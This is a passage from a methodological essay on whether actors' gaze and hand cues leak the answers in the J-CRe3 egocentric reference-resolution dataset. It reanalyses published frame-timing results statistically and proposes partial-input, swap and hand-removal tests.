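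They were much worse at telling whether the actor would place the ball or hand it over. From the eyes alone they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised placing 85% of the time but did worse than chance on giving. The researchers suspected that viewers expected the ball to go on the table, and confirmed this with clips that stopped before the actor had given any cue. Most viewers chose placing for those too. Viewers could thus tell a lot from the gaze about where the ball was going, which is what matters for reference resolution, but little about what the actor would do with it.

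A model tested on J-CRe3 has a harder task than these viewers did. They watched the actor from the front and could see the eyes, whereas the head camera faces away from the eyes. Duarte and colleagues' three directions were also widely separated, while cups on a shelf may be only a few centimetres apart. The 85% shows that an informed person's gaze carries the information, but a model would get less of it from head-camera video.

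### Before the sentence ends, or before it begins

The actor can know what the master wants before the sentence ends. In Gregori and colleagues' study, participants' eyes started moving before the instruction was over, because they could usually work out the object by then. Their eyes moved earliest in tasks where the instruction named the object near the beginning.

Japanese word order makes this likely in J-CRe3 as well. The verb normally comes last, so in a request to fill the biggest cup with water, the speaker would usually mention the cup before "fill". Suppose the word for "cup" ends 0.5 seconds into a 2-second sentence. If the actor reacts like Tanenhaus and colleagues' listeners, the eyes move at about 0.75 seconds. If the cup is within reach and the rest goes as in Gregori and colleagues' study, the eyes land on it at about 0.9 seconds and the hand gets there at about 1.5 seconds,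 half a second before the sentence ends. In practice, an actor would often let the master finish before reaching, but there is less reason to delay a look or a turn of the head.

When the master leaves out the object, as in "bring over here", no word marks when the actor could first identify it. The actor may have worked it out from the earlier conversation, before the master starts to speak.

An actor who has memorised the script can look at the object even earlier. None of these experiments timed such actors, but Perrett and colleagues' participants are a useful comparison because they also knew what they were going to do next. Suppose the master speaks for 2 seconds and the actor picks up the tape 1 second after that. If the actor first looks at the tape 4 seconds before picking it up, as people did on average in their own kitchens, the look comes 1 second before the master starts speaking.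 If the actor's head turns too, the tape is already near the middle of the picture, so a frame from before the request may still contain cues.

This could be less of a problem than it appears from the arithmetic. The actor may still be busy with the previous request or deliberately hold back to look natural. A brief glance without a head turn would not be visible in the video.

But knowing the script could also make the actor's looks more accurate. Listeners in Tanenhaus and colleagues' study often looked at the wrong apple because they didn't yet know which one the speaker meant. A rehearsed actor doesn't need to check the other apple, so the actor's early looks probably land on the right object more often than a first-time listener's.

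## Comparing scores before, during and after the words

An actor who doesn't know the script can respond to a request only after hearing some of it. Ueda and colleagues relied on this to look for actor cues in J-CRe3 without making new recordings. They used a frame-timing split, grouping the video frames by when they occurred relative to the words and scoring each group separately. If the actor's looks and grasps help the model, it should do better on later frames, because the actor has had more time to respond.

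### How the split works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a phrase that refers to an object, and note when the utterance containing it starts and ends.
2. Collect the frames from the start of that utterance to the start of the next one, whichever actor speaks next.
3. Assign each frame to the first half of the utterance, the second half, or the time afterwards.
4. Run the model on every frame and calculate Recall@k for each group.

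Suppose the master says "Fill the biggest cup with water" between 10.2 and 12.2 seconds into a recording, and the robot actor replies at 14.6 seconds. With one annotated frame per second, the frame at 11 seconds falls in the first half of the command, the one at 12 in the second half, and those at 13 and 14 after it. If the actor starts reaching for the cup at 12.5 seconds, only the last two frames can show the hand near it.

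The model gets the same written text with all four frames, so it has the whole sentence even for a frame from before the actor heard the word "cup". Any change in its score between frames therefore comes from the picture. That makes the split a reasonable test, but other things in the picture change besides the actor's response.

The split is also easy to compute because it requires only the start and end times of the utterances, with no retraining or access to the model's internals.

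### The result for J-CRe3

Ueda and colleagues applied the split to the 18 dialogues they had kept out of the training set. They tested only direct references, in which a phrase such as "the cup" names or points to its object.

| Frames | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of the utterance | 110/305 (0.361) | 144/305 (0.472) | 149/305 (0.489) |
| Second half of the utterance | 120/328 (0.366) | 164/328 (0.500) | 168/328 (0.512) |
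| After the utterance | 60/192 (0.313) | 76/192 (0.396) | 80/192 (0.417) |

They note that scores are higher in the second half than in the first, and conclude that the actor's behaviour gives the model a clue. They therefore advise anyone evaluating a system on J-CRe3 to focus on the earlier frames.

The advice is a sensible precaution, but the table gives it little support. In the second half, the model ranked a correct box first in 120 of 328 cases. At the first half's success rate, it would have done so in about 118, so the difference in Recall@1 is about two cases.

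The scores after the utterance are a bigger problem for the conclusion. By then the actor has heard the whole request, so a model that relies on the actor should do best on these frames, but this model did worst on them by all three measures. Following the advice would therefore slightly raise this model's Recall@1, from 0.352 (290/825) over all three groups to 0.361 for the first half alone.

### How uncertain the difference is

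A rough calculation shows how far chance could have moved these numbers. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is the typical size of the error that comes from testing a limited number of cases. For Recall@1 in the two halves of the utterance, it is

√(0.361 × 0.639 / 305 + 0.366 × 0.634 / 328) ≈ 0.038.

The difference is 0.005. Its 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about −0.07 to +0.08, so the data are compatible with the model doing anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to 8 points better in the second half. The difference divided by its standard error, known as *z*, is 0.14, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require before calling a difference statistically significant. If the true success rates were identical, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 89% of the time.

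The same calculation for the other measures gives these differences, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Comparison | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half minus first half | +0.5 (−7.0 to +8.0) | +2.8 (−5.0 to +10.6) | +2.4 (−5.4 to +10.2) |
| After minus second half | −5.3 (−13.7 to +3.0) | −10.4 (−19.2 to −1.6) | −9.6 (−18.4 to −0.7) |

The gain in Recall@5 from the first half to the second is still far from significant (*z* = 0.70). All three measures rise, but they aren't independent evidence, because every hit for Recall@1 is also a hit for Recall@5 and Recall@10. The only intervals that exclude zero are for the drop after the utterance, which is the opposite of what was predicted. Even that drop is not firmly established, because the table contains six comparisons and two of the intervals only just exclude zero.

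These intervals assume that the cases are independent, which isn't quite true. The 18 dialogues contain 262 direct references, but the three groups add up to 825 cases. Each reference therefore seems to count about three times, mostly because the model has to find the same object in several frames. Two frames of the same cup, taken a second apart, are almost the same test, so repeats within a group make the true interval wider. But many references probably appear in both halves, which makes the interval narrower, because a cup that is hard to find in one half tends to be hard to find in the other. The published totals don't show which effect is larger.

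The test was also too small to find a modest effect. Suppose the true difference is 5 points, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With a success rate of about 0.36, the number of independent references needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 / 0.05² ≈ 1,450.

Ueda and colleagues had groups of 305 and 328, so the difference would have to be about 11 points to have the same chance of being detected.

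### How a leak could go unnoticed

The split therefore doesn't show whether the actor's behaviour helped the model. A made-up example illustrates how a fairly large leak could produce the same table.

Suppose that a model finds 30% of referents from the words alone. When the actor's cue is visible, it also finds half of those it would otherwise have missed. If the cue is visible in 10% of first-half frames and 20% of second-half frames, the scores are

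0.30 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.335 in the first half, and

0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.370 in the second.

The second-half score is 7 points too high, but the gap between the halves is only 3.5 points, which a test of this size would usually fail to detect.

There may be no gap if the actor knows the script and turns to the cup before the master mentions it. If the cue is visible in 20% of the frames in both halves, the model scores 0.370 in each, so the split shows no difference even though both scores are 7 points too high. These scores are close to the real ones of 0.361 and 0.366, but a model that found 36% of referents from the words alone would produce almost the same numbers.

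This is also the main weakness of the advice to focus on earlier frames, which are safer only if the cue has not yet appeared. The split has no group from before the utterance, so it can't show whether the actor was already facing the right object when the master began to speak.

The split covers only direct references, so a small effect there would be weak evidence of a small effect for omitted objects, where the actor's hand is likely to help most.

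### What else changes with time

Even a large, reliable difference in scores between early and late frames would need interpretation, because scores change over time for several reasons besides the actor's response to the words.

#### Replies and the robot's own lines

The period after an utterance often ends before the actor has done anything. In the J-CRe3 script about packing a doll, the master asks for some bubble wrap, and the robot says "Yes, of course" before handing it over. The reply counts as a new utterance, so the handover falls outside all three groups for the master's request, which can remove the frames where the cue is strongest. Ueda and colleagues also usually start a new utterance when a speaker pauses for more than half a second after a complete thought. In the 18 dialogues, a new utterance began every 5.9 seconds on average, including the time spent speaking.

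The robot actor's own lines create the opposite pattern. In the same script, the robot fetches the tape and then asks "Is this okay?" The actor is holding the tape before the first word and may put it down or hand it over soon afterwards. On such a line, a model that follows the hand should score higher on early frames than on late ones.

The tested dialogues include similar lines. A Japanese conference paper from March 2024 by the same team (植田 and colleagues) discusses a held-out example in which the speaker asks whether someone is still drinking "this" or whether to wash it. This is presumably the robot talking about a wine glass. The published split doesn't separate the two speakers. If the cue gets stronger over time in the master's requests and weaker in the robot's questions, the two trends could cancel out. The robot's lines could also explain part of the drop after the utterance.

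#### Where the noun comes

The word being tested can come before or after the middle of an utterance. In a four-second request, if the noun comes half a second in, the second half begins 1.5 seconds later, which is enough time for an actor to turn and perhaps start reaching. If the noun comes three seconds in, the second half begins one second before it.

One request can contain both cases. In another example from 植田 and colleagues, the master asks the robot to put away some toys and then fetch a book from the second shelf. The toys come early in the Japanese sentence and the book later, so the actor may already be looking at the toys during the second half. That gaze would help a model find the toys but make the book harder to find.

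#### Size and visibility

An object usually gets bigger in the picture as the actor approaches, and bigger objects are much easier for a model to find. 植田 and colleagues measured this on 15 held-out dialogues with another model, GLIP:

| Share of the picture that the object takes up | Recall@1 |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.5% | 82/297 (0.276) |
| 0.5% to 5% | 147/301 (0.488) |
| Over 5% | 99/145 (0.683) |

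A small change in object size could easily produce the half-point difference that Ueda and colleagues found between the two halves of the utterance with their own model. If 10% of the objects moved from the smallest size group to the middle one, and the success rate in each group stayed the same, Recall@1 would rise by 0.10 × (0.488 − 0.276), or about 2 points, which is four times that difference.

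Size is hard to classify because it is partly an actor cue: the actor walked towards this cup because they knew the master wanted it. But a larger, clearer view of the cup could help the model even if the model hasn't learned a rule such as "choose the object that is getting bigger".

Late frames can be harder because of blur, a hand covering the object or a glance away to the next place. 植田 and colleagues describe a case in which the referent was a kitchen knife that had looked larger in an earlier frame. The model gave the right box a probability of 0.45 in the later frame. Using the correct tracking labels to bring in the result from the earlier frame raised the probability to 0.71. The earlier frame gave the better view, even though the actor had had less time to respond.

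If the object leaves the picture altogether, the frame has no correct box and does not count toward Recall@k. The cases after the utterance therefore include only objects that stayed in view or came into it.

#### Different references in each group

The three groups don't contain the same references. At one frame per second, an utterance that lasts 0.8 seconds has at most one frame, in either its first or second half. Long utterances have several frames in both halves. A reference has frames in the last group only if the silence before the next utterance was long enough.

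The mix of expressions in each group matters because some expressions are harder than others. In the GLIP experiment, 植田 and colleagues found a Recall@1 of 0.450 for common nouns, but only 0.300 for demonstratives such as "this". If one group has 20 percentage points more demonstratives than another and 20 points fewer common nouns, its expected score is 3 points lower, even if the model and the actor behave exactly the same in both groups.

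### A better timing test

A better test would score the model on the same reference at several times. For "the biggest cup", a tester could use frames from two seconds before the word "cup", one second before, the moment it begins, and one and two seconds after. Comparing each reference with itself would largely cancel out differences between easy and hard objects. The tester should use only references whose object is visible at every time point, and report how many references this excludes.

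Comparing the same references also requires less data. Suppose that between two time points the model gains a correct answer for 10% of references and loses one for 5%. The net difference is 5 points. The number of references needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460.

The original design would need about 1,450 references in each of two groups. The 262 direct references in the held-out dialogues would still be too few, but J-CRe3 has 1,568 in total. A researcher could test on all 93 dialogues by dividing them into five parts and training the model five times, each time holding out a different part. References without a clear view at each time point would still have to be excluded.

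Cecchinato and colleagues used this kind of paired comparison to test whether earlier conversation helps a model find an object. They kept the picture and the final instruction the same, changed only the conversation before it, and calculated the change in IoU for each item, with 95% intervals. When they replaced the conversation with an irrelevant one, the average IoU fell by 0.279 for the 232 ambiguous instructions and by 0.001 for the 248 clear ones. The clear instructions are a useful control because the model shouldn't need the conversation to understand them. A timing test could add a similar control by using the same frames to ask for an object that the actor isn't about to handle. If the model finds that object more easily too, the improvement is more likely to come from a sharper picture than from the actor's hand.

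#### Timing from the noun

J-CRe3 records when each utterance begins and ends, but a test of this kind needs the time of each word. Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) showed in *MM-Conv* that this is practical. They recorded 6.7 hours of conversation in virtual reality, in which one person described the objects in a simulated flat to another. Software transcribed the speech, people corrected the transcript, and a second program matched each word to its place in the audio. The researchers could then link each of 4,211 referring expressions to the frame the speaker saw at that moment.

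A tester could do the same for J-CRe3, because the released data includes audio of the actors recorded with close microphones. The images would take more work, because they have boxes only once per second and the tester would have to draw more for the frames in between. When a speaker leaves out the noun for an object, the tester could use the start of the verb instead, though it is an imperfect substitute.

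MM-Conv doesn't have J-CRe3's problem, because the person wearing the headset is the speaker, so a hand pointing at the object belongs to the person who chose the words. But it does show how much a single frame can reveal. Deichler and colleagues asked online workers to click on the object that a phrase referred to, and the workers found the right one for 37% of pronouns from only one frame and one utterance. The researchers think the speaker's visible pointing hand probably helped. Models often put the box around the hand or something near it instead of following the gesture. A model may fail to interpret a visible cue, which is another reason a flat timing curve can't show that a recording is free of cues.

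#### Resampling and a baseline without words

Frames from the same dialogue aren't independent evidence, so the tester can resample whole dialogues. With 18 dialogues, a computer draws 18 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in scores between early and late frames. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. With only 18 dialogues the interval would still be rough, which is another reason to use all 93.

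The tester should also train the model more than once. Inadumi, Ueda and Yoshino (2025) trained each of their own models on J-CRe3 three times with different random starting points in *Disambiguating Reference in Visually Grounded Dialogues*. For three of the versions they compare, the standard deviation of Recall@1 across runs was 0.8 to 2.4 points. These are overall scores from other models, and a difference between early and late frames might vary less. Still, a half-point difference from a single model is small by comparison.

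Finally, the tester needs a baseline at each time point from a model that chooses an object from the picture alone, without the words. If both this baseline and the full model improve after the noun, the picture probably reveals the answer. If only the full model improves, a clearer view is the more likely reason. The baseline is especially useful for frames before the noun, where a high score could mean that a rehearsed actor is already facing the object, or that the object is large or common. Comparing only frames in which the object takes up a similar share of the picture would remove the benefit of size and leave the hand and the object's position as the main cues.

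### How later studies treated the advice

None of the three later studies based on J-CRe3 recordings reports scores by frame timing or mentions the warning about the actor.

Inadumi and colleagues used frames from the start of an utterance to its end, while the original evaluation continued until the next utterance began. This change leaves out the period when the actor is most likely to be carrying out a request, so it partly follows the advice. But they don't give the actor's behaviour as a reason for the change, and they combine the two halves of the utterance into one score. The same change would have raised the original model's Recall@1 from 0.352 to 0.363 (230/633).

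Their appendices give separate results for nouns and pronouns, for different grammatical relations and for longer stretches of dialogue, along with an analysis of how confident the models were. A split by time would have fitted easily among these analyses. Ueda is an author of both papers, so lack of awareness probably doesn't explain its absence.

The question will matter more if researchers follow the paper's suggestions for future work. Inadumi and colleagues' models process one image at a time and sometimes give inconsistent answers for the same object in different frames. The researchers propose models that use video and track users' movements from frame to frame. The master's movements, such as pointing, would be fair evidence. But a video model would also have access to the head camera's movement, which can reveal where the robot actor turned before reaching.

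Combining frames would also make a timing split harder to interpret. The tracking method that 植田 and colleagues tried scores each object by its highest confidence in the current frame or any earlier one. If the actor's hand makes the model confident about a cup at 13 seconds, the cup still has at least that score at 14 seconds, even if the hand has moved away. But the method doesn't use later frames, so what the actor does afterwards doesn't affect the early scores.

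Atuhurra and colleagues, who had a different purpose, paired pictures with the text of the dialogues and had another AI model, GPT-4o, mark each answer from one to ten. Each of the 142 pairs got a single score for reference resolution, so dividing the published results by time would require running the evaluation again. They note that people's posture and gaze change during a dialogue, but they treat this as something a robot should learn to track and don't consider that these changes might reveal the answer.

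The original timing matters much less for Cecchinato and colleagues, because the actor in the picture is not responding to their newly generated instructions. But the actor could still have influenced those instructions. An AI model described each picture, and a second one used the description to write the instruction. If the actor was holding a cup in front of the camera, the description may have been more likely to mention that cup, and the new instruction more likely to ask for it. Cecchinato and colleagues could check for this by counting how often the object in the actor's hand is also the correct answer.

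## Removing the words, the hands or the answer

A frame-timing split leaves the pictures unchanged and relies on the actor's cue getting stronger over time. A more direct test of whether a model uses a cue is to remove information and see how much of the score remains. A tester can withhold the request, so that anything the model still gets right comes from the picture. The tester can also paint out the actor's hands, or reword the request so that it no longer specifies which object the master wants.

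### Removing the words

If a model can draw a box around the object the master asked for without receiving the request, something in the picture reveals which object it is. A model that receives only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) lists the usual steps: choosing which part to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and scoring it on the shortened test examples.

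Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) ran this test in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* on Google-Ref, which has about 26,000 photographs and 104,000 phrases that each single out one object. They gave the model the correct boxes for the objects in a photograph, so it only had to choose among them.

| Input | Right object ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
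| Picture and phrase | 70.5% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Picture only | 41.1% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| Random choice | 20.4% | 40.3% | 55.7% |

Without any phrase, the model picked the right object twice as often as random guessing would. Cirik and colleagues also point out that its top two guesses included the right object more often (73.1%) than the full model's first guess was right (70.5%). That comparison favors the picture-only model because it gets two guesses.

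Nobody in these photographs was acting on a request. Cirik and colleagues think the result comes from how the dataset's makers chose the objects. They collected phrases for an object only if the photograph contained several of the same type, so types that rarely appear in groups were rarely the answer. Of the 90 types, 43 were the target less than 1% of the times they appeared, and a model can learn to ignore those. J-CRe3 probably has a similar bias, because people ask a household robot for cups and tape but not for ceiling lamps. So if a model scored high on J-CRe3 without the words, the actor would be only one possible reason.

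In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the check with two much newer models, replacing every phrase with "the one" and asking the models to draw a box. They also built a harder benchmark of the same name, in which each picture has several objects of the target's type and at least one of them fits part of the description.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, full phrase | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, "the one" | InternVL-3-14B, full phrase | InternVL-3-14B, "the one" |
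| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefCOCO | 92.7% | 35.1% | 92.0% | 35.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 38.0% |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 38.3% | 88.5% | 38.2% |
| Ref-Adv | 58.3% | 21.4% | 52.3% | 22.8% |

RefCOCOg is another name for Google-Ref, so its wordless scores can be compared with the 41% from 2018. They are close, even though the newer models had to draw their own boxes. Guessing could explain part of these scores. A RefCOCOg picture has an average of 1.64 other objects of the target's type, so a model that guessed the type correctly and then chose at random would be right at least 1/2.64, or about 38%, of the time. For Ref-Adv, with 4.01 others, the same calculation gives 20%, which is also close to what the models scored. A wordless score is hard to interpret without such a chance level.

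Dong and colleagues did not train their models on pictures without phrases. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, warn against using partial inputs to test a model trained on complete ones, because its answers may reflect only how it handles input unlike its training data.

Testing without training can also miss cues that a model could learn. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by removing pictures rather than words. They divided a benchmark's questions into five groups, trained a text-only model on four of them, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been scored. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test about the layout of rooms in videos, and 24.2% on MMStar, a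 test whose makers had selected questions that need the picture. Both scores are close to guessing, so without training the two benchmarks would have seemed equally sound. After training, the model reached 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only 29.5% on MMStar.

For acted video, a tester would keep the pictures and withhold the words. All the frames from one dialogue should stay in the same group because they are very similar. When Brown and colleagues kept questions about the same scene together for a similar reason, the score of one of their simpler models on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Even with whole dialogues kept together, a model could still learn which of the laboratory's objects come up often, because J-CRe3 has only one room.

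A picture-only model can succeed without using a shortcut. The master may be in view and pointing, which is a cue a robot is entitled to use. The model may also reason its way to a sensible guess. In a kitchen, for example, an empty cup next to a full kettle is a good guess whoever is wearing the camera. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that answered multiple-choice questions after seeing only the options. Their written reasoning included recalling facts and eliminating options, as well as shallower tricks.

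### The centre-box and hand-contact baselines

A trained picture-only model's score doesn't show which feature the model used. Two fixed rules are easier to interpret and need no training.

The centre-box baseline chooses the object nearest the middle of the picture:

1. List the boxes in the frame, leaving out people, hands and large furniture.
2. Measure the distance from the centre of each box to the middle of the picture.
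3. Choose the box with the shortest distance.

The hand-contact baseline chooses the object that the robot actor is touching:

1. Find the robot actor's hands, ignoring the master's.
2. List the boxes that either hand touches.
3. Choose the only one, or the one nearest the middle if there are several. If there are none, choose any box in the frame at random.

Suppose a picture is 1,280 by 720 pixels, so its middle is at (640, 360). The centre of the biggest cup is at (700, 440), which is √(60² + 80²) = 100 pixels from the middle. A small cup is 240 pixels from the middle and a kettle is 60, so the centre-box baseline selects the kettle. If the actor's hand is on the biggest cup, the hand-contact baseline selects that cup.

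A few details could distort the results. The rule leaves out furniture because a table that fills the picture has its centre near the middle and would be chosen too often. References to furniture then need a separate count. A head camera may also sit at an angle, so that whatever the wearer is facing usually appears a little below the middle, but the tester can estimate the usual spot from the training dialogues. The annotators' boxes would give the rules an advantage over a model, which can choose the right cup and still lose the point for an inaccurate box. The rules should therefore use boxes drawn by software.

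For the hand-contact baseline, a single score is not enough. If the actor is touching something in 40% of frames, the touched object is the referent in 70% of those, and a random choice is right 25% of the time in the rest, the score is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.43.

The 70% is the useful figure because it measures how well the hand's position predicts the answer when the hand is on something. A high score for either rule would show that a program without language can find many of the referents in that recording. The centre-box baseline, for example, would do well on Spigler's simulated robots.

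### Cues that need a word as well

A dataset can still contain shortcuts even if a picture-only model scores low on it. Feng and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They added a code word to each sentence. One code word alone gave no information about the answer, but a model that saw both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

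The original data contained a milder case. A model that read only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a person, raised its accuracy to 74.6%. With that noun, the model solved 15% of the examples it had missed with the second sentence alone.

In acted video, the actor might carry a cup in one hand and a kettle in the other. Without the words, the hand-contact baseline is right about half the time. With only the word "cup", it could be right every time, still without comparing any sizes. A tester should therefore also run a version that receives only the noun from the phrase, discards every box of the wrong type and then applies the same rule. In the worked example, the centre-box baseline would then discard the kettle and choose the biggest cup.

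Cirik and colleagues built a system that used the phrase only to work out the type of object. Its first guess was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 40.1% for a similar system with no phrase. The full model was right 70.5% of the time, so the rest of the phrase also helped.

### Does the full model use the same cue?

The standard objection to partial-input baselines is that they test a different model from the one being evaluated. A picture-only model has to use the actor's hand because it has no other cue to the answer, while a model that also receives the request may have learned to rely on the words.

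Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models that can often answer from one sentence of a pair ignore the other. On SNLI, their model was right 70% of the time from one sentence alone and 91% from both. They then chose examples that a simpler model could answer correctly, often from that one sentence, and edited the other sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied only on the unedited sentence would have kept its old answer. On 600 edited examples, the full model scored between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% for the other. They conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a full model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but not proof.

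Elazar and colleagues studied the same question on a larger scale, with ten datasets, and got a less reassuring answer. They replaced part of each input with the same part of another example and counted how often the model changed its answer. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, models changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when given a different passage, even though a model could do very well on that test with part of the input missing. On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, the rate was only 47% to 82%. On a set of questions about pictures, the BLIP model changed its answer 65.1% of the time when given a different picture and 89.6% when given a different question. Even an ideal model would not reach 100% on the picture swaps, because the old answer was still correct in 4 of the 25 that the researchers checked by hand.

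So the objection is sound, but it has to be tested for each model and dataset. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what a benchmark score proves, because the hand is a confound however the model reached its answer.

#### Swapping the request

A similar swap would work for J-CRe3. The tester keeps the frame where the actor is holding the biggest cup but asks for the kettle on the counter. If the model still boxes the cup, it isn't following the words. A random request from another dialogue would often mention something not in the picture, so the new request has to name another visible object, preferably one of similar size.

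After such a swap, the score drops by more than the cue had inflated it. The earlier model picks the held cup whenever there is one and is right half the time from the words alone. It scores 0.80 when the actor holds the right cup in 60% of frames and no cup in the rest. After the swap, the held cup is always wrong, so the model is right only in half of the other 40% of frames, and its score falls by 0.60 to 0.20. Without any hand, it would have scored 0.50, so the cue had inflated the original score by only 0.30. The other 0.30 of the drop occurs because the hand now misleads the model.

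A model's mistakes are also informative when the cue and the correct answer disagree. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) rearranged the steps in cooking videos out of their usual order and asked models which came first or last. They also used blank and unrelated videos. Across these tests, 56% to 70% of each model's errors were the answer that the wording made most plausible. J-CRe3 should contain natural conflicts like these, such as frames in which the actor is still holding the tape from the last request. If a model's wrong boxes land on the held object much more often than on other objects of similar size, it is probably following the hand.

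*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a stricter version for AI systems that look for the mistake in a record of another agent's work. The researchers move one cue in the record but leave the mistake where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. In a kitchen picture, this would mean moving the hand to a different cup. Pfungst did much the same to the horse Hans when he deliberately gave false signals. The researchers also check accuracy, because a system can depend on a cue without following it to the wrong place. For example, a model might not follow the hand to the wrong cup but still fail to find the right one once the hand has moved.

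### Removing the hands

Painting out the hand measures what the model can do without a hand, rather than with a misleading one. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with unscripted cooking videos from head-worn cameras. Software outlined the hands and the handled object, tracked them across frames, and replaced one or the other with plausible background. The resulting test, DEHOI, has 2,652 videos without hands and 2,652 without the objects. The viewer or model is told what the object is and must name the action, such as stirring or pouring.

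Eighteen people watched 96 of the clips and chose from ten verbs. Nobody saw a clip in more than one version. Tateno and colleagues gave three models the same clips and choices.

| | Original | Objects removed | Hands removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73.6% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| LaViLa | 52.1% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Helping Hands | 55.2% | 49.0% | 38.5% |
| Tateno and colleagues' own model | 56.2% | 53.1% | 44.8% |

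People lost only 3.1 points when the hands were removed, compared with 9.7 when the objects were removed. All three models lost more without the hands than without the objects, even the one that Tateno and colleagues had trained to depend less on hands. One clip changes a model's score by about one point, so the smaller differences mean little, but LaViLa got 17 fewer clips right without the hands, which is a substantial drop.

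On the full set of videos, with 97 verbs to choose from, models differed in whether they did worse without hands or without objects. LaViLa fell from 18.5% to 10.3% without hands and to 12.7% without objects. LLaVA-Video-7B, which was trained on a wider range of videos, fell from 26.9% to 24.3% without hands and to 21.0% without objects. Tateno and colleagues' own model lost about the same either way. It had depended much more on hands when it had only ten verbs to choose from, so the answer options can change how much a model appears to rely on hands.

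The method behind these results applies to J-CRe3, and so does the finding that some models trained on head-camera video depend heavily on hands. But the results don't show that a model would use a hand to find a referent, because hands are fair evidence of what someone is doing and DEHOI reveals the name of the object.

#### What painting leaves behind

Painting over a hand can lower a model's score for reasons other than the hand's absence. The software has to fill in the part of a cup that was behind the fingers, and the model may not recognise the result. Tateno and colleagues tested their own model for this effect. When they painted over a piece of background instead, its accuracy on the original videos fell only from 26.9% to 26.1%. Adding blur or distortion to the painted areas changed its accuracy by at most 0.5 points. They did not report the same check for the other models.

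Painting over the hands can also leave the answer visible. A hand-shaped smudge still marks the object next to it, and a model trained on painted pictures could learn to look for smudges. A cup the actor was lifting now hangs in the air. People recognised most actions in DEHOI without seeing any hands, so an object's motion is clearly informative in video. In a single frame, the cup is still large and close to the middle because the actor's head was turned towards it.

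A test on J-CRe3 would need three versions of each frame: the original, one with the hand painted out, and one with a patch of the same size painted somewhere else. Suppose Recall@1 is 0.37 on the originals, 0.36 with the patch elsewhere and 0.30 without the hand. About one percentage point of the loss is then due to the painting itself and about six to losing the hand. The tester should repeat the comparison on frames where the actor is holding something other than the referent. If removing the hand lowers the score there too, damage to the picture is the more likely explanation.

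Even if the hand were painted out perfectly, a score that didn't drop would show only that this model didn't need the hand in these frames. The model might be using the object's position instead. A tester could check this by cropping each wide-angle frame at random, so that the referent is no longer near the middle more often than other objects.

### Removing the answer from the words

A request such as "pass me the mug" doesn't specify which mug if there are two identical ones. If a model still picks the intended mug more often than chance, it must be using something other than the words. Unlike a picture-only baseline, this test runs the full model on an ordinary request, so the input isn't unusual.

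JAG-D, the benchmark that Cecchinato and colleagues built from J-CRe3 pictures, makes such a test possible. Of its 480 newly written instructions, 232 are ambiguous without the earlier conversation. The researchers report each model's accuracy with the conversation and the gain over its accuracy without it, so subtraction gives the accuracy without it. For Qwen3-VL, this is 84.5 − 60.3 = 24.2% when the instruction leaves out the object and 62.1 − 6.9 = 55.2% when several identical objects fit. The results without the conversation, converted into numbers of items, are:

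| Why the instruction is ambiguous | Items | Qwen3-VL | GLIP | MDETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several identical objects fit | 58 | 32 (55%) | 12 (21%) | 8 (14%) |
| Several objects share the stated attribute | 55 | 29 (53%) | 11 (20%) | 13 (24%) |
| It uses a pronoun | 61 | 13 (21%) | 5 (8%) | 2 (3%) |
| It leaves out the object | 58 | 14 (24%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

Qwen3-VL found the intended object in 88 of 232 cases (38%) from instructions that should not have been enough to identify it. It also scored 38% when an irrelevant conversation replaced the original.

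The 55% may be no better than guessing. With two identical mugs in view, a model that picked one at random would be right half the time, and the 95% interval for 32 out of 58 runs from about 42% to 67%. If there were usually three or four mugs, 55% would be well above chance, but Cecchinato and colleagues don't report how many objects matched each instruction.

When the object is missing from the instruction, 14 out of 58 (24%, with an interval of about 15% to 37%) looks more surprising, because a room contains many things that someone could pass. The verb narrows the choice by ruling out objects such as a sofa. If four plausible objects remained, 24% would be roughly chance, but if ten remained, it would be more than twice chance.

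If there is a real effect, it has at least three possible causes:

- **Prominence.** The model may choose whatever is large, central and clearly visible, and such objects may often be the target.
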